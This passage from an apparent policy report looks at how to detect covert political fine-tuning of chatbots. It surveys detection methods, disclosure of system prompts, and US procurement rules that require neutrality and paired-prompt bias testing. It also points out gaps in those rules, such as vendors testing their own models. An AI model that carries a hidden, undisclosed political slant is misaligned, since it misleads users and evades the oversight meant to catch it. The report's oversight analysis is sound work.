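The closest thing to an exception is the earlier work on Qwen. Haselhorst and colleagues' imitation method and Zhong and Raghunathan's weight comparison both picked out Chinese political subjects, but the researchers were demonstrating their methods rather than investigating a complaint.

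The detectors may still be useful for finding political fine-tuning. The public cases include only models whose answers were odd enough for people to notice, so they are weak evidence of how often a slight political tilt goes unnoticed.

### What developers have to disclose

Developers decide how much to tell the public about a chatbot's instructions. xAI and Anthropic publish system prompts, and OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, but many commercial prompts remain secret. A published prompt also doesn't show what the company did in training.

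In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, Vought (2025) told federal agencies to require ideological neutrality in new contracts for language models. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Under that wording, a slant may be acceptable if the seller discloses it, but not if it is hidden.

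For every purchase, an agency must request an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. It can also ask for system prompts, the results of paired-prompt tests, and information about any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. If the seller didn't develop the model, the agency can also ask what fine-tuning the seller added. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights where possible. The contract rules don't apply to national security systems, and agencies don't have to apply them to models they download under a free, open-source licence.

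The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turns this into a contract clause. Contractors must test for political bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and retest every year. They must give notice before making significant changes that are likely to affect neutrality, including changes to the sources of training data. A contractor who builds on another company's model must, on request, describe any fine-tuning and its expected effect on bias. The department can withhold payment if a contractor breaks the clause and doesn't fix the breach.

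The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has proposed a similar clause for purchases made through it. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August 2026, the date of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The revised draft keeps the neutrality requirement, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*.

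Hickok (2026) objects that the budget office's rules let sellers evaluate themselves. This is a serious weakness for detecting covert political fine-tuning, because the company that runs the bias test may have done the fine-tuning. An agency could reduce this weakness by writing its own paired prompts and keeping them secret until the test.

The rules also cover some kinds of tuning better than others. The Energy Department's requirement to describe fine-tuning applies to a reseller that adjusts somebody else's model, and the notice of changes applies to a model that changes during a contract. Neither applies to a developer that gave its own model a political slant before the first sale, and nothing in the memorandum or the clause requires that developer to provide an earlier checkpoint for comparison.
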